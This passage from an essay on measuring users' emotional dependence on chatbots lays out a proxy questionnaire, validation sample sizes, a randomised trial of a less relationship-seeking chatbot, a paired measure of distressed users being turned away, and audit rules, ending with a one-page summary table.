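- I have put off work, sleep or seeing people to use one.
- I would rather take a personal problem to a chatbot than to a person.
- I hide how much I use them.

The fourth statement is there because preferences may shift early. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI and MIT trial, people's preference for human support fell by 10.3% and their preference for AI support rose by 11.6% after 28 days of personal conversations. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so the cause is uncertain. Researchers would flag anyone whose average score was above 3, and would also test hours of use and classifier results as rival proxies on the same people.

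### Size the validation study

Suppose 6% of flagged people and 4% of the others become cases within 24 months. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.06 − 0.04)²

which is about 1,860. If both rates were ten times lower, the study would need about 19,500 people per group.

The groups must still be this large when the study ends. Suh and colleagues lost 23.5% of their participants and Zhang and colleagues lost 62.9%. Losses in that range would raise the starting number to between 2,430 and 5,010 per group. The plan assumes a 30% loss, so each group would start with 2,660 people. If 6.1% of people score above the midpoint, as in Suh and colleagues' sample, researchers would have to screen about 44,000 volunteers to find enough flagged people.

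A larger sample does not correct the bias that arises if people who become dependent are more likely to drop out. Heavier users of Character.AI were less likely to return for the second survey. Suppose half of the flagged people who became dependent dropped out, along with 30% of everyone else. Researchers would then find dependence in 4.4% of the remaining flagged group, when the true rate was 6%. The rate in the other group would be 4%, so they would probably conclude that the questionnaire predicted nothing. Researchers should therefore set aside money to trace and interview a random 300 of those who leave.

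They should also record everyone's loneliness, mental health and social contact at the start, and compare people whose starting levels were similar. This reduces the problem in the table above but does not remove it.

Even a clear result would have limited uses. Suppose the questionnaire flags 6% of users, and 6% of flagged users become cases, compared with 4% of the rest. About 91% of all cases will then occur among unflagged users, because there are so many more of them, and 94 out of 100 flagged users will not become cases. The score could help compare versions of a product, but it would be far too weak to justify restricting anyone's account. Researchers should also check whether risk rises steadily across the whole range of scores, just as patients' cancer risk falls steadily as their doctor's adenoma detection rate rises, because a single cut-off discards much of the information.

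### Change the product at random

The next step is to test whether lowering the questionnaire score lowers the harm. A service would randomly give half of a group of consenting users a less relationship-seeking chatbot. This chatbot would not claim to have feelings or to have missed the user, and would not try to prolong a goodbye. When users brought it a personal problem, it would ask who else they could talk to. The other half would keep the current chatbot.

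Kirk and colleagues' results make reducing a chatbot's warmth a sensible change to test. Attachment was highest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, and the researchers placed typical 2025 models closest to that level. Making a chatbot warmer than usual for two years to see whether people came to harm would be unethical, but testing a cooler version raises less concern.

Each person would keep the assigned manner for 24 months, even when a new model replaced the old one. The trial could outlast any single model because it tests a setting that the developer can carry over to the next. To detect a reduction in cases from 4% to 3%, the trial would need about 5,300 people per group, or 7,600 if 30% dropped out.

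If the score falls within six months and cases have fallen by month 24, the developer has some reason to use the score as a target. If the score falls but cases do not, the questionnaire may still identify people at higher risk, but lowering their scores does not protect them. One trial is not enough to settle this, so the service should run others in parallel, for example on the break reminders OpenAI has added to long sessions.

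### People in distress who get turned away

A developer under pressure to reduce dependence could make its chatbot cold or have it end emotional conversations. The paired measure is the share of conversations with people in distress in which the chatbot refuses to engage or gives only a helpline number. Two clinicians would grade each conversation without knowing which version produced it, and a third would settle disagreements. Disagreements will be common, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

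Comparing 1,500 distressed conversations from each version gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5%. A rise of that size would stop the change, even if the dependence score had improved.

Two results suggest that this could happen. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes. The service should therefore introduce a cooler manner gradually and ask users about distress in the following weeks. It should also check whether ordinary conversations are affected, as OpenAI did when it gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety concerns. OpenAI found that everyday responses stayed broadly comparable.

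### Decide before the outcomes arrive

If recruitment took the first half of 2027, the last interviews would be in mid-2029. Until then, the service would judge each new version by a provisional rule. It would give the new version to some consenting users for three months while others kept the old one, and collect 10,000 completed questionnaires from each group. The new version would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the share of users flagged was entirely below one percentage point.

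If 6% of users are flagged under both versions, the new one will pass about 85% of the time. If the new version really raises that share by one percentage point, it will pass only about one time in forty. At the rates assumed above, and if the chatbot caused the whole difference in risk, one extra point would mean two more cases per 10,000 users, or 20,000 more in a service with 100 million users.

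The rule also needs audit experiments. An outsider would randomly select one in five of the changes to the chatbot's manner, voice or memory that pass the rule. About 9,600 users would keep the new setting and another 9,600 would keep the old one for 24 months, and then both groups would take the same interview. Even if 30% of users drop out, that is enough to detect a rise in cases from 4% to 5%. Whole new models are harder to audit, because few developers will keep an old one running for two more years.

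The questionnaire would stop being a target after either of two findings. The first is a validation study whose confidence interval for the difference between groups excludes the expected two-point gap. If both groups had a rate of 4%, that interval would run from about −1.3 to 1.3 points, which is narrow enough to exclude the gap. The second is a product trial in which the score falls but the confidence interval for the change in cases excludes a one-point reduction. In the second case, researchers could still use the questionnaire to decide whom to study.

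### The plan on one page

| Task | Decision |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Failed attempts to cut down, with neglect of work, study or close relationships, for at least three months; judged by interview at 24 months |
| People and attribution | Adults who use any chatbot weekly; cases attributed to chatbots as a class |
| Proxy | Five questions every three months, sent by an independent body; flag an average above 3 |
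| Rival proxies | Hours of use and share of conversations flagged by a classifier |
| Records | Monthly use by model and purpose; loneliness, mental health and social contact at the start |
| Validation | 2,660 flagged and 2,660 other people, to keep 1,860 in each group; trace 300 of those who leave |
| Randomised test | A less relationship-seeking manner against the current one for 24 months; 7,600 people per group |
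| Paired measure | Distressed people turned away, graded by clinicians; stop the change if the share rises from 3% to 5% |
| Provisional threshold | Confidence interval for the increase in flagged users entirely below one percentage point after three months |
| Audit | One in five passing changes, chosen by lot; 9,600 people per group for 24 months |
| Retire the proxy if | Flagged people do not have the expected extra risk |
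| Stop using it as a target if | A product change lowers the score but not the number of cases |
| Expiry | The provisional threshold lapses at the end of 2029 unless the validation study has reported |
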